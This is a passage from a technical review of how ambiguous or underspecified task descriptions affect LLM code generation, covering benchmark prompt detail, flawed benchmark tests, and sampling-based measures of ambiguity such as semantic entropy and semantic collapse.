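|---|---|---|
| Signature and any set-up code only | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| Original benchmark prompt | 0.866 | 0.667 |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full detail | 0.860 | 0.967 |

On HumanEval, a summary of 100 words was already as good as full detail. ParEval scores kept rising to the end.

The model solved nearly half of the ParEval problems without any description. One signature names the function `prefixSum` and gives it an input list `x` and a list called `output`. A prefix sum is a standard operation that replaces each number with the running total, so anyone who knows the term can infer the task from the name alone, which they couldn't do from the name `f`. A benchmark prompt can still be a fairly complete specification after its description is removed.

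The scores at full detail are less informative because Zi and colleagues required this same model to reach a pass@1 of at least 0.8 on the detailed prompts, and edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts to meet that threshold. The detailed prompts also break the solution into steps, so the improvement comes partly from explaining how to write the program, and not only from reducing ambiguity about what it should do.

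### When less detail gives better code

The HumanEval score in the table falls at the last step, and Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts can overload a model. Akli and colleagues found many cases in which removing information turned a wrong program into a right one. On LiveCodeBench, lexical vagueness repaired an average of 41 programs per model and broke 43, so the net change was only −0.2 points. Deleting a constraint repaired an average of 29 and broke 39. Repairs were much rarer on HumanEval, where deleting a constraint repaired about one program for every five it broke.

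One repaired program had to find the length of the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path between two cities. With the original prompt, the model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the limit on road lengths was deleted from the prompt, the model used the correct formula. Akli and colleagues think that the limit, together with a note to beware of overflow (numbers too large for the computer's format), had led the model to use a memorised shortcut. In another problem, replacing "currency" with "resource" led a model to process exchanges in the right order.

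Their general explanation is that certain words, names and limits lead the model to a familiar but unsuitable solution, while vaguer text makes it work from the structure of the problem. They classified 54 cases in which deleting text from the task fixed Claude Sonnet 4's solution. In 35%, they judged that the deleted constraint had suggested a wrong algorithm. In the largest group, 39%, the algorithm was already correct before the deletion, and the code had only read the input in the wrong format.

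This explanation is plausible for single examples but hard to confirm, because a reader who sees a wrong program and a right one can usually find some word in the prompt to blame. As evidence that the original prompts were at fault, Akli and colleagues point to the tasks that improved in at least two models, 69 for lexical vagueness and 27 for deleted constraints. If each model's repairs had fallen on random tasks, we would expect about 58 and 31, so the overlap is weak evidence of a shared cause. The experiment also didn't measure how much results vary between runs, since each model answered each prompt once. Akli and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses for controlled experiments to test, and it would be premature to advise anyone to leave out constraints on purpose.

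### What people ask coding agents

To find out what real requests contain, Kim and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to record. Their snapshot held 5,851 sessions. They took the first request from each and kept those that asked the agent to write new code or to debug, which left 1,589. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. Some were plans that a model had produced, and others were text that a tool had inserted. Removing them left 718 requests.

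GPT-5.4 then sorted the content of each request into categories based on GitHub's forms for reporting problems. The categories for bug reports are the problem statement, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, the computing environment, and additional information. The categories for feature requests are the problem statement, the motivation, and additional information. Kim and colleagues applied the same scheme to 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

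Real requests contained 1.4 of these kinds of information on average, against 2.9 for benchmark problems. A problem statement was the only content of 64.2% of the real requests and 2.5% of the benchmark problems. The other categories differed as follows:

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
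| Environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The real requests weren't especially short, probably because some developers paste in long error messages. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. Developers could also add details later in the session, so the first message doesn't include everything the agent eventually learned.

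Refactoring is almost absent from this comparison. Only two of the 1,231 problems in the two benchmarks were refactorings, and Kim and colleagues excluded both problems. The real requests were limited to new code or debugging, which will have removed most refactoring requests. A developer who asks for more readable code seems likely to write no more than one who reports a crash, but these data can't confirm it.

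### Rewriting benchmark problems to match

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to contain the same mix of information as the real requests, in the same casual style. They did not change the code or the tests. All seven models they tested solved fewer of the rewritten tasks. Solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points (range 4.0 to 8.0), or roughly one in seven of the tasks each model had solved before. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

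As the previous section reported, casual style alone had no significant effect. To find out which information mattered, Kim and colleagues removed one category at a time from the rewritten bug reports and tested four of the models. Removing additional information, environment details and reproduction steps together lowered scores by 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by a further 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for every model. In feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

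Stating the desired behaviour helped, which fits the view that agents lack a specification. But the models were not the strongest available, and the rewritten prompts were still more detailed than many real ones. For SWE-bench Pro, the agent still received any interface description that came with the task, including function signatures that a user would seldom supply.

The scores may be lower because agents fail to work out a sensible behaviour from the shorter request, or because they choose a sensible behaviour that differs from the one in the tests. One shortened request, for the documentation generator Sphinx, begins "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing". A developer could treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms or merge them without reporting an error. The deleted text may have specified which behaviour was wanted, and the tests still require that behaviour.

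### Tests that settle open questions

Tests can enforce a choice that even the complete problem report leaves open. One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix a crash in Django, a framework for building websites, that occurs when someone submits a very large year in a date-selection form. The report doesn't specify what the form should return in that case. The tests accept only the text "0-0-0", so a fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the tests.

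The example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which calls such tests overspecified. Tests are overspecified if they would fail any reasonable, correct fix written by a competent developer who had read the task but not the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the task description and the tests and gave a score from 1 to 4. A task counted as overspecified if both models scored it 3 or higher. On 206 tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. All 206 were fairly clear cases, so the procedure may do worse on borderline tasks.

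The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu note that submissions that passed a flagged task must have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it from training.

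OpenAI's own audits found the same defect. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the February 2026 audit examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, though the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. In the July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated process judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken, which OpenAI summarised as about 30%. Overly strict tests were among the main causes. Three people had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, partly to remove such tests, so the problem is evidently hard to spot by reading.

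Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags by running code. They had a model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions did not support, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 submissions, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they forced the same procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. That is an upper limit because a loosened test can accept incorrect patches. For example, one accepted any absolute file path that contained the program's name, even a wrong one.

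### Errors in both directions

Tests can also accept programs that break a stated requirement. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each patch, a model looked for requirements in the task description that the patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the description called for the behaviour it checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the patches were wrong, which lowered the overall share of solved tasks from 50.6% to 33.2%.

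The share of patches rejected was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% for SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tasks and tests written from scratch. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had to store the location of album artwork in a database. Its patch never created the necessary column, but passed because the only graded test checked whether the program could find the image files.

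On SWE-bench Verified, the correction by Yao and colleagues lowers the share of solved tasks by about 6 points, and the one by Aggarwal and Hu raises scores by at most 7 to 12 points. We can't simply add the two, because they come from different agents and the second is an upper bound. Both are large enough to matter when leading systems are a few points apart.

Yao and colleagues also found open questions that the official tests did not settle. They classified 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks as underspecified. In one, the agent had to add a flag to a text display to show whether the view was "following the end" as new lines arrived. The description didn't define the flag for a display with automatic scrolling off. It could mean only that the view was at the end, or also that it would follow new text. The reference solution used the second meaning, and all 30 examined patches used the first.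 The official tests checked only displays with automatic scrolling on, where both meanings give the same result, so every patch passed.

These 29 tasks show how tests can come to reject valid solutions, although their current tests do not. Someone strengthening the benchmark might write a test based on the reference solution's behaviour, and all 30 patches would then fail for choosing the other reading. Adding a sentence to the task description would avoid this, but would make the task even less like a real request.

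The figure of 29 depends on a rule of thumb. Yao and colleagues counted a requirement as ambiguous if the description didn't state it and more than half of the models with passing patches failed to meet it. They acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because nobody tests it, or may all misread the task in the same way, which is the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis describe.

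### Missing information as a cause of sensitivity

When a model reacts strongly to a prompt's wording, the cause may be missing information in the prompt rather than brittleness in the model. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that this explains a significant part of the sensitivity researchers have measured. Many earlier experiments used prompts that contained only a text and a cue for the answer, without naming the task or the permitted labels. A model that receives a film review in this form may continue the review instead of classifying it as positive or negative.

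Pecher and colleagues compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the labels, using three sizes of Llama model. With Llama 3.1 before it was trained to follow instructions, the fuller prompts raised average accuracy on film reviews from 69.2% to 85.4% and reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6.

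In other cases, fuller prompts made results worse. With the basic version of Llama 3.2, they lowered accuracy on film reviews from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled the standard deviation. On news articles, the basic versions of all three models did worse with fuller prompts when Pecher and colleagues took the answer from the label probabilities. Adding two examples of each label to the minimal prompts cut the standard deviation on film reviews from 4.0 points to 0.4 for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1, but the basic version's rose to 20.0. Missing information clearly contributes to sensitivity in some settings, but supplying it does not reliably reduce that sensitivity.

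The coding evidence supports a related claim, that missing information can matter more than style. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, omitting the desired behaviour from bug reports lowered scores far more than restyling the reports did. But that result is about the level of scores, while Pecher and colleagues' argument is about how much scores vary between equivalent wordings. Testing their argument on code would require several paraphrases of a sparse request and several of a complete one, which none of the coding experiments above included. *Code Roulette* comes closest, since it reports greater variation on open-ended tasks, but those tasks were also less familiar to the models.

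Akli and colleagues' counts offer some evidence against a simple transfer to code. Their lexical vagueness is roughly a rewording, so one would expect it to matter less on LiveCodeBench's richer prompts, and averaged over all ten models, it does. But for Claude Sonnet 4, it changed the outcome, in one direction or the other, on 11% of LiveCodeBench problems and 8% of HumanEval problems. For GPT-5-mini, which one of the paper's tables labels GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 12% and 9%. Both models solved almost all of HumanEval, which leaves little room for change there, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how many of the changes were noise. Still, the near-zero average on LiveCodeBench doesn't mean that these models were insensitive to its wording.

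Tasks also differ in the kind of information that is missing. Listing the two permitted labels in a classification prompt essentially completes the specification. A bug-fix request often leaves out the intended behaviour, which the user may know and can usually state in a sentence. A request to "refactor this for readability" leaves out preferences that the requester may not have settled. Adding "keep the loop and name the constant" would probably make the rewrites of `f` more alike, but mainly by narrowing the set of acceptable answers.

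Even where missing information is the whole cause, the sensitivity remains a practical problem for users, because most of them write sparse requests. Robustness on a contest problem with constraints and worked examples is weak evidence of robustness on a one-line request. An agent in a real project can recover some of the missing context from callers, existing tests and the style of neighbouring files. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the agents could search the whole project but still solved about a seventh fewer tasks when given the shorter requests.

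## Measuring ambiguity by comparing what sampled programs do

To measure how ambiguous a description is, an evaluator can have a model write several programs for it, then run them all on the same inputs and check whether they do the same thing. If the description has two interpretations, one might expect some programs to follow each. This method is more direct than using a pass rate and needs no reference solution. A pass rate can't measure ambiguity because a vague request and a hard problem can lower it equally.

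### From sampled programs to an entropy

Details differ between papers, but the usual procedure is:

1. A model writes K programs for one description, at a temperature above 0 so that they can differ.
2. The evaluator prepares a set of inputs for all the programs to share. Often a model proposes a few, and a script then varies them by type, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
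3. Every program runs on every input. The evaluator records each output, or the type of error if the program crashes. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call this record an execution signature.
4. Programs with identical records form a behaviour cluster.
5. Each cluster's share is its number of programs divided by K.
6. The semantic entropy of the shares p₁, p₂, … is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

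The mixed-list problem from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose the request is "return the maximum of a mixed list", and a model writes ten programs (invented here) that follow the three readings:

| Programs | Reading | `[3, 9.5, "pear", 7]` | `[4, 2.5, "fig"]` | `[8, 1, 5]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Largest number of any kind | 9.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | Largest integer | 7 | 4 | 8 |
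| 1 | Last entry alphabetically, with numbers treated as text | "pear" | "fig" | 8 |

The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

If all ten programs behaved alike, the entropy would be 0. If each behaved differently, it would be log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The measure depends on how even the split is as well as on the number of clusters, so a 5/5 split gives 1 bit and a 9/1 split gives 0.47. (Natural logarithms would give 0.90 instead of 1.30 for the mixed list, so entropies from different papers are comparable only if they use the same base.)

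Identical outputs on a few inputs don't prove that two programs always agree. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent on every input (*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, 2026), so comparing outputs on shared inputs is an approximation. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) instead uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs in advance. It also weights the clusters by the probabilities the model assigned to the programs' text, and trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the entropy will be high or low. One version of the classifier predicts this before the model has written any code, but it requires access to the model's internals.

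### Treating any disagreement as ambiguity

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reduces the measurement to a yes-or-no rule. If the sampled programs form more than one cluster, or equivalently if the entropy H is greater than 0, the description is ambiguous and the model should ask the user about it. The paper states the assumption behind this rule, which is that a requirement can be read in different ways if a model responds to it with programs that do different things.

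They applied the rule to 427 hand-checked MBPP problems, and it flagged 140 (33%). For each flagged problem, GPT-4 compared one program from each cluster and wrote an average of 2.85 clarifying questions. Ten people answered the questions, and GPT-4's pass@1 on the whole set rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see the unit tests with the expected outputs, so their answers may have included details that a real user would not have had in mind. The extra information helped on problems where the model was inconsistent, but this doesn't establish that the descriptions were ambiguous, since a model can also be inconsistent because it sometimes makes mistakes.

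The rule also becomes stricter as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model misreads a clear task or codes it incorrectly 2% of the time. Ten samples have an 18% chance of including at least one such program, and fifty samples have a 64% chance. The rule is therefore much more likely to classify the same description as ambiguous when more programs are sampled. Entropy is less affected, because one odd program in fifty adds little to it.

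### Rewriting the description to remove the disagreement

Jia and colleagues use the clusters to edit the description automatically. Their system, SpecFix, samples 20 programs and checks each cluster against any input-output examples in the description. It selects the largest cluster that satisfies every example. If none does, a model repairs a program from the largest cluster to fit the examples. The model then receives the selected and rejected programs and makes a small change to the description so that it specifies the selected behaviour and excludes the rest. SpecFix repeats this up to three times.

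One description includes the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants. In the other 10%, it swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, as the example in the description required. SpecFix added the word "Additionally" to show that these were separate operations, and every program generated from the revised description was correct.

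Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. In an earlier version of the paper, SpecFix changed 23.9% of the descriptions and raised pass@1 on those by a relative 33.7%, or by 4.3 percentage points over the complete benchmarks. Descriptions repaired by one model also raised other models' pass@1 by an average of 9.6%, although a few combinations got worse. The final version, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025), dates from September 2025, and its figures supersede these.

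Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, reducing entropy alone raised pass@1 by 0.9%, improving agreement with the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. In one task, a program had to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or deleting only the extra copies. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs deleted only the extra copies, which contradicted the example in the description. The entropy was 0, so Mu and colleagues' rule would have classified the description as clear, but SpecFix found the problem because it could check the programs against the example.

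When a description contains no example, SpecFix favours the most common behaviour. For the mixed list, it would therefore rewrite the request to ask for the largest number. If the repair worked, the entropy would fall from 1.30 bits to 0, but a user who wanted the largest integer would have almost no chance of getting it, down from 30%. Lower entropy after a repair shows that the model has become more consistent, but the user still has to check that the new reading is the right one.

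### How often and how far programs disagree

Semantic entropy ignores how different two clusters are. Programs that differ only for an empty list count as much as programs that differ for every list. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, instead measure pointwise incoherence, the probability that two randomly sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. If dᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which clusters i and j differ, the estimate from a set of samples is

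incoherence = 2 Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over each pair of clusters once

In the mixed-list table, the largest-number and largest-integer programs differ on one input out of three. The alphabetical program differs from each of the others on two out of three. The incoherence is therefore

2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × ⅓ + 0.6 × 0.1 × ⅔ + 0.3 × 0.1 × ⅔) = 0.24

Valentin and colleagues treat disagreement as evidence of error, whereas Mu and colleagues treat it as evidence of ambiguity. They assume that each task has one correct program, so if two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the probability that a single program is wrong, which gives

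incoherence ≤ 2 × error

For the mixed list, the bound puts the error at 12% or more, whichever of the three readings the user had in mind. The actual error would be 17% if the user wanted the largest number, 27% if they wanted the largest integer and 60% if they wanted the alphabetical entry. The bound fails only if the user would accept more than one of the readings, because two programs could then give different outputs and both be right.

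Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and compared their behavior on 1,000 inputs. They detected disagreement on 69% of the MBPP tasks where a model made errors and 66% of the HumanEval ones. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by test results. But a model's programs could all agree and still be wrong. On MBPP tasks where they all agreed, the average error was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks.

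In May 2026, He and colleagues proposed two scores that weight disagreement by distance. Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) is Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, again counting each pair of clusters once. Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE) measures only how far the alternatives lie from the first sampled program, which is the one a user would normally receive:

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d(c, i), summed over every cluster i other than c

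where c is the first program's cluster. The distance also takes account of crashes. An input on which only one of two programs crashes adds the full cost of 1, two different types of error add 0.8, and two errors of the same type add 0.6. For the mixed list, SDE is 0.12. DSDE is 0.17 if the first program returns the largest number and 0.60 if it is the alphabetical one.

He et al. used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate correct from incorrect programs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. On LiveCodeBench, DSDE achieved 0.81 to 0.84 with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for semantic entropy and 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence.

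The use of distance probably does not explain these gains. Although He and colleagues class incoherence as a yes-or-no comparison, Valentin and colleagues define it so that a pair of programs that differs on one input in ten counts a tenth as much as a pair that differs on all of them. If no program crashes, SDE is exactly half the incoherence, so the two would rank tasks identically on the same programs and inputs. The gap for GPT-4o-mini, 0.826 for SDE against 0.534 for incoherence, must come from the treatment of crashes or from other differences in how He and colleagues ran the two methods. The semantic entropy method in the comparison relied on a language model to decide which programs were equivalent, so its low score is weak evidence against entropy over behaviour clusters.

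### When every program makes the same choice

These methods can detect an ambiguous description only if the model's programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis (July 2026) tested whether they do, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. They used Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory rewrites of 378 MBPP tasks. They also used versions of 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems from which Akli and colleagues had deleted a constraint. The LiveCodeBench problems were all newer than January 1, 2025, which Richter and Papadakis give as the models' knowledge cutoff.

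The altered descriptions did increase disagreement on average, raising incoherence by a factor of 2.79. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports a similar effect on Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 tasks with 5,216 ambiguous versions, where models frequently wrote incompatible programs for the same prompt. But the average hides a large group of tasks with no disagreement at all. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, in which all samples for an underspecified description fall into one behaviour cluster. With ten samples, it occurred in the following shares of tasks:

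| Altered descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

The invented mixed-list programs above split 6/3/1, but when Richter and Papadakis sampled models on the real MBPP task, the programs all returned the largest number, whether or not it was an integer. The entropy was therefore 0, but every program failed because the benchmark's tests require the largest integer.

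Collapse can be harmless, since a model may settle on the reading the user wanted. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental if all the programs agree and none passes the original tests. On MBPP, this happened on 10% to 16% of tasks with their original descriptions and on 23% to 55% of altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With the original descriptions, it also happened on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench problems. Altering the descriptions multiplied the HumanEval rate by 1.07 to 3.67 but barely changed the LiveCodeBench rate (a factor of 0.92 to 1.00), so most of the detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench probably has little to do with missing information.

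In these figures, a program counts as wrong if it fails the original tests, even if the altered description allows what it does. If the description contradicts itself, only the resolution that matches the original task passes. The result is therefore better evidence that models give no sign when a description leaves a choice open than that they choose badly.

The exact collapse rates may not be reliable. With independent samples, the rate should fall more and more slowly as the number of samples grows, because tasks with common alternatives stop collapsing first. But Qwen3-32B's rate on HumanEval fell by 3 points between 5 and 10 samples, then by 47 points between 10 and 25. Its published pass rates on incomplete MBPP descriptions are also identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes, which suggests a copying error. The main finding doesn't depend on Qwen3-32B, though, because the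 other two models still collapsed on 44% to 62% of the altered MBPP tasks at 25 samples.

### Dialogues in which the question never comes

Richter and Papadakis then simulated the kind of dialogue that Mu and colleagues had proposed. GPT-4.1-mini sampled programs for an altered description and asked a question if they formed more than one cluster. A second language model played the user and answered using knowledge of the intended program. The answer was added to the description, and the process repeated until all the programs formed one cluster. The user then received one of them.

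| Altered descriptions | Correct without dialogue | Correct after dialogue | Wrong, with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% |

The dialogues helped with ambiguous and incomplete descriptions, but between 11.0% and 49.7% of tasks ended with a wrong program and no question. A more helpful user could not have changed that, because the model never asked. Even when it did ask, the question could miss the main problem, since the model derived it from differences among its own programs. If every mixed-list program returns the largest number but they differ on an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. (Whether a question is worth asking is a separate matter, which some benchmarks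 score directly.)

On the MBPP variants, the share of tasks with programs that agreed but were wrong rose to between 37.3% and 76.5% after one question. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes this as clarification raising detrimental collapse. That makes the questions sound harmful, but a dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so every task still wrong at the end falls into this category. For ambiguous MBPP descriptions, the final rate of 48.7% is what remains after the 51.3% of correct answers. The questions made the programs more alike, including many of the wrong ones, but also made more of them correct. After one round of questions on the ambiguous descriptions, the pass rate had already risen from 36.4% to 46.8%.

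### How much ten agreeing samples establish

Ten identical results may seem convincing, but they can easily miss a less common reading. Suppose programs outside the main cluster make up a share ε of what the model would write. The probability that k independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this probability at or below δ, an evaluator needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. Valentin and colleagues derived this bound for detecting disagreement, and Richter and Papadakis applied it to semantic collapse.

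For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and k = 10, ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten agreeing samples therefore rule out only alternatives with a combined probability above about 26%. If the model writes a program that returns the largest integer 10% of the time, ten samples would miss that reading about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Twenty-five samples lower the limit to about 11%, and ruling out alternatives above 1% takes about 300 samples.

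Richter and Papadakis estimate that one run through the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $13 at 10 samples per task and $391 at 300. A developer might pay for 300 samples per function for a few critical functions, but that would be expensive for a whole codebase. He et al. found that DSDE achieved an AUROC of 0.78 on LiveCodeBench with just three programs and three inputs per task. A sample that small can help decide which programs to review first, but it can't establish that a description has only one reading.

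### Choice of inputs and temperature

The number of clusters depends on the inputs. If an evaluator ran the ten mixed-list programs only on `[8, 1, 5]`, all of them would return 8 and the entropy would be 0. Adding an empty list to the inputs could instead split a cluster. If three of the six largest-number programs return `None` for it, the other three crash, and the remaining clusters stay whole, the cluster sizes become 3/3/3/1 and the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.90 bits. This split counts as extra ambiguity only if someone will actually pass an empty list.

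A model that generates the test inputs may miss the same cases that its programs miss. Richter and Papadakis used the benchmarks' own test inputs for their main results, then repeated the analysis for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 generated inputs per task. On most of the altered benchmarks, the rate of detrimental collapse rose by a factor of 1.03 to 1.14 because the generated inputs separated fewer of the wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, it fell by about half. Tasks outside benchmarks usually have no official inputs, so their measured ambiguity depends partly on how good the generated inputs are.

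More inputs did not help much. When Valentin et al. increased the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 with GPT-4o, the share of faulty MBPP tasks on which they detected disagreement rose only from 68% to 74%. He et al. found no clear trend between 10 and 1,000 inputs. For the mixed-list request, a single list containing both a decimal number and a string is more useful than thousands of lists of integers.

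Exact matching of outputs fails on tasks that allow several correct outputs. BigCodeBench, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, includes programs with random steps and side effects, so two valid programs can return different values. He et al. therefore grouped BigCodeBench programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini, DSDE's AUROC was 0.67 on BigCodeBench and 0.84 on LiveCodeBench.

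Temperature also affects every measure. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. In Richter and Papadakis's experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, the same change lowered detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 15.1% to 10.3%. Entropy therefore depends on the model and its settings as well as the description, so evaluators comparing two descriptions should keep the model, the temperature and the number of samples the same.

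### Ambiguity, difficulty and missing readings

Richter and Papadakis conclude that disagreement between samples expresses the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty can come from difficulty as well as ambiguity. Even when a contest problem states exactly what the program must do, the samples can form five clusters because the model makes five different mistakes. In their results, incoherence at ten samples was 22% to 29% on the altered LiveCodeBench contest problems and 3% to 7% on the altered HumanEval tasks, although deleting constraints had lowered pass rates about as much or more on HumanEval. The LiveCodeBench problems probably produced more disagreement because they were harder.

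Reading one program from each cluster can help separate the two causes. The largest-number and largest-integer programs both fit the mixed-list request, so their disagreement suggests an ambiguity. If one of them returned the smallest number, the disagreement would suggest a bug. However, somebody has to judge what the description allows, which automatic clustering was supposed to avoid.

No number of samples will reveal a reading that the model never produces. The sampling bound covers only the programs the model might write, and the user may have wanted a different one. Combining programs from several models, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* does, could uncover more readings, but models with similar training may miss the same ones. The method also can't distinguish between readings that differ only in style, so all correct rewrites of `f` would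 fall into one cluster however different they looked.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* suggests that disagreement shows up more readily when a model translates requirements into formal logic instead of code. Of 64 medical-device requirements, 12 (18.8%) produced more than one distinct logical version. This is weak support, because ten programs disagreed at a higher rate in Richter and Papadakis's experiment, on 27% to 50% of the altered MBPP tasks. The requirements also came from a different field and, unlike the MBPP tasks, had not been altered to be underspecified.

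The paper's own benchmark inserts a known open choice into each task and supplies two reference implementations, so an evaluator can tell which option a model's program follows even when all the samples agree. But somebody has to think of the alternatives in advance, so the approach works for building a benchmark but can't find an unexpected ambiguity in a new request.

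## Measuring ambiguity when every correct answer behaves the same

Comparing what programs do can't measure the ambiguity of a refactoring request, because every correct refactoring does what the original did. The semantic entropy of ten correct rewrites of `f` is 0, and it would also be 0 for ten correct responses to "rename `r` to `result`", which leaves almost nothing open. To tell the two requests apart, an evaluator has to compare how the programs are written or examine the request itself.

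### Counting designs

Suppose a model answers "refactor this for readability" with these ten programs (invented here), which all keep the name `f` and the original behaviour:

| Programs | Design | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Local variables renamed, nothing else | `r` becomes `result` and `i` becomes `index` |
| 3 | Comprehension | A list comprehension replaces the loop |
| 3 | Extracted helper | The check for missing and non-positive values moves into a new function |

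The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, with designs in place of behaviour clusters:

H = 0.4 log₂(1/0.4) + 2 × 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.53 + 1.04 ≈ 1.57 bits

This design-level entropy is close to the maximum for three classes (log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits). For "rename `r` to `result`", the ten programs would presumably share one design, so the entropy would be 0. The evaluator has to run tests first and discard any program that changes behaviour, or a buggy program could be counted as an extra design.

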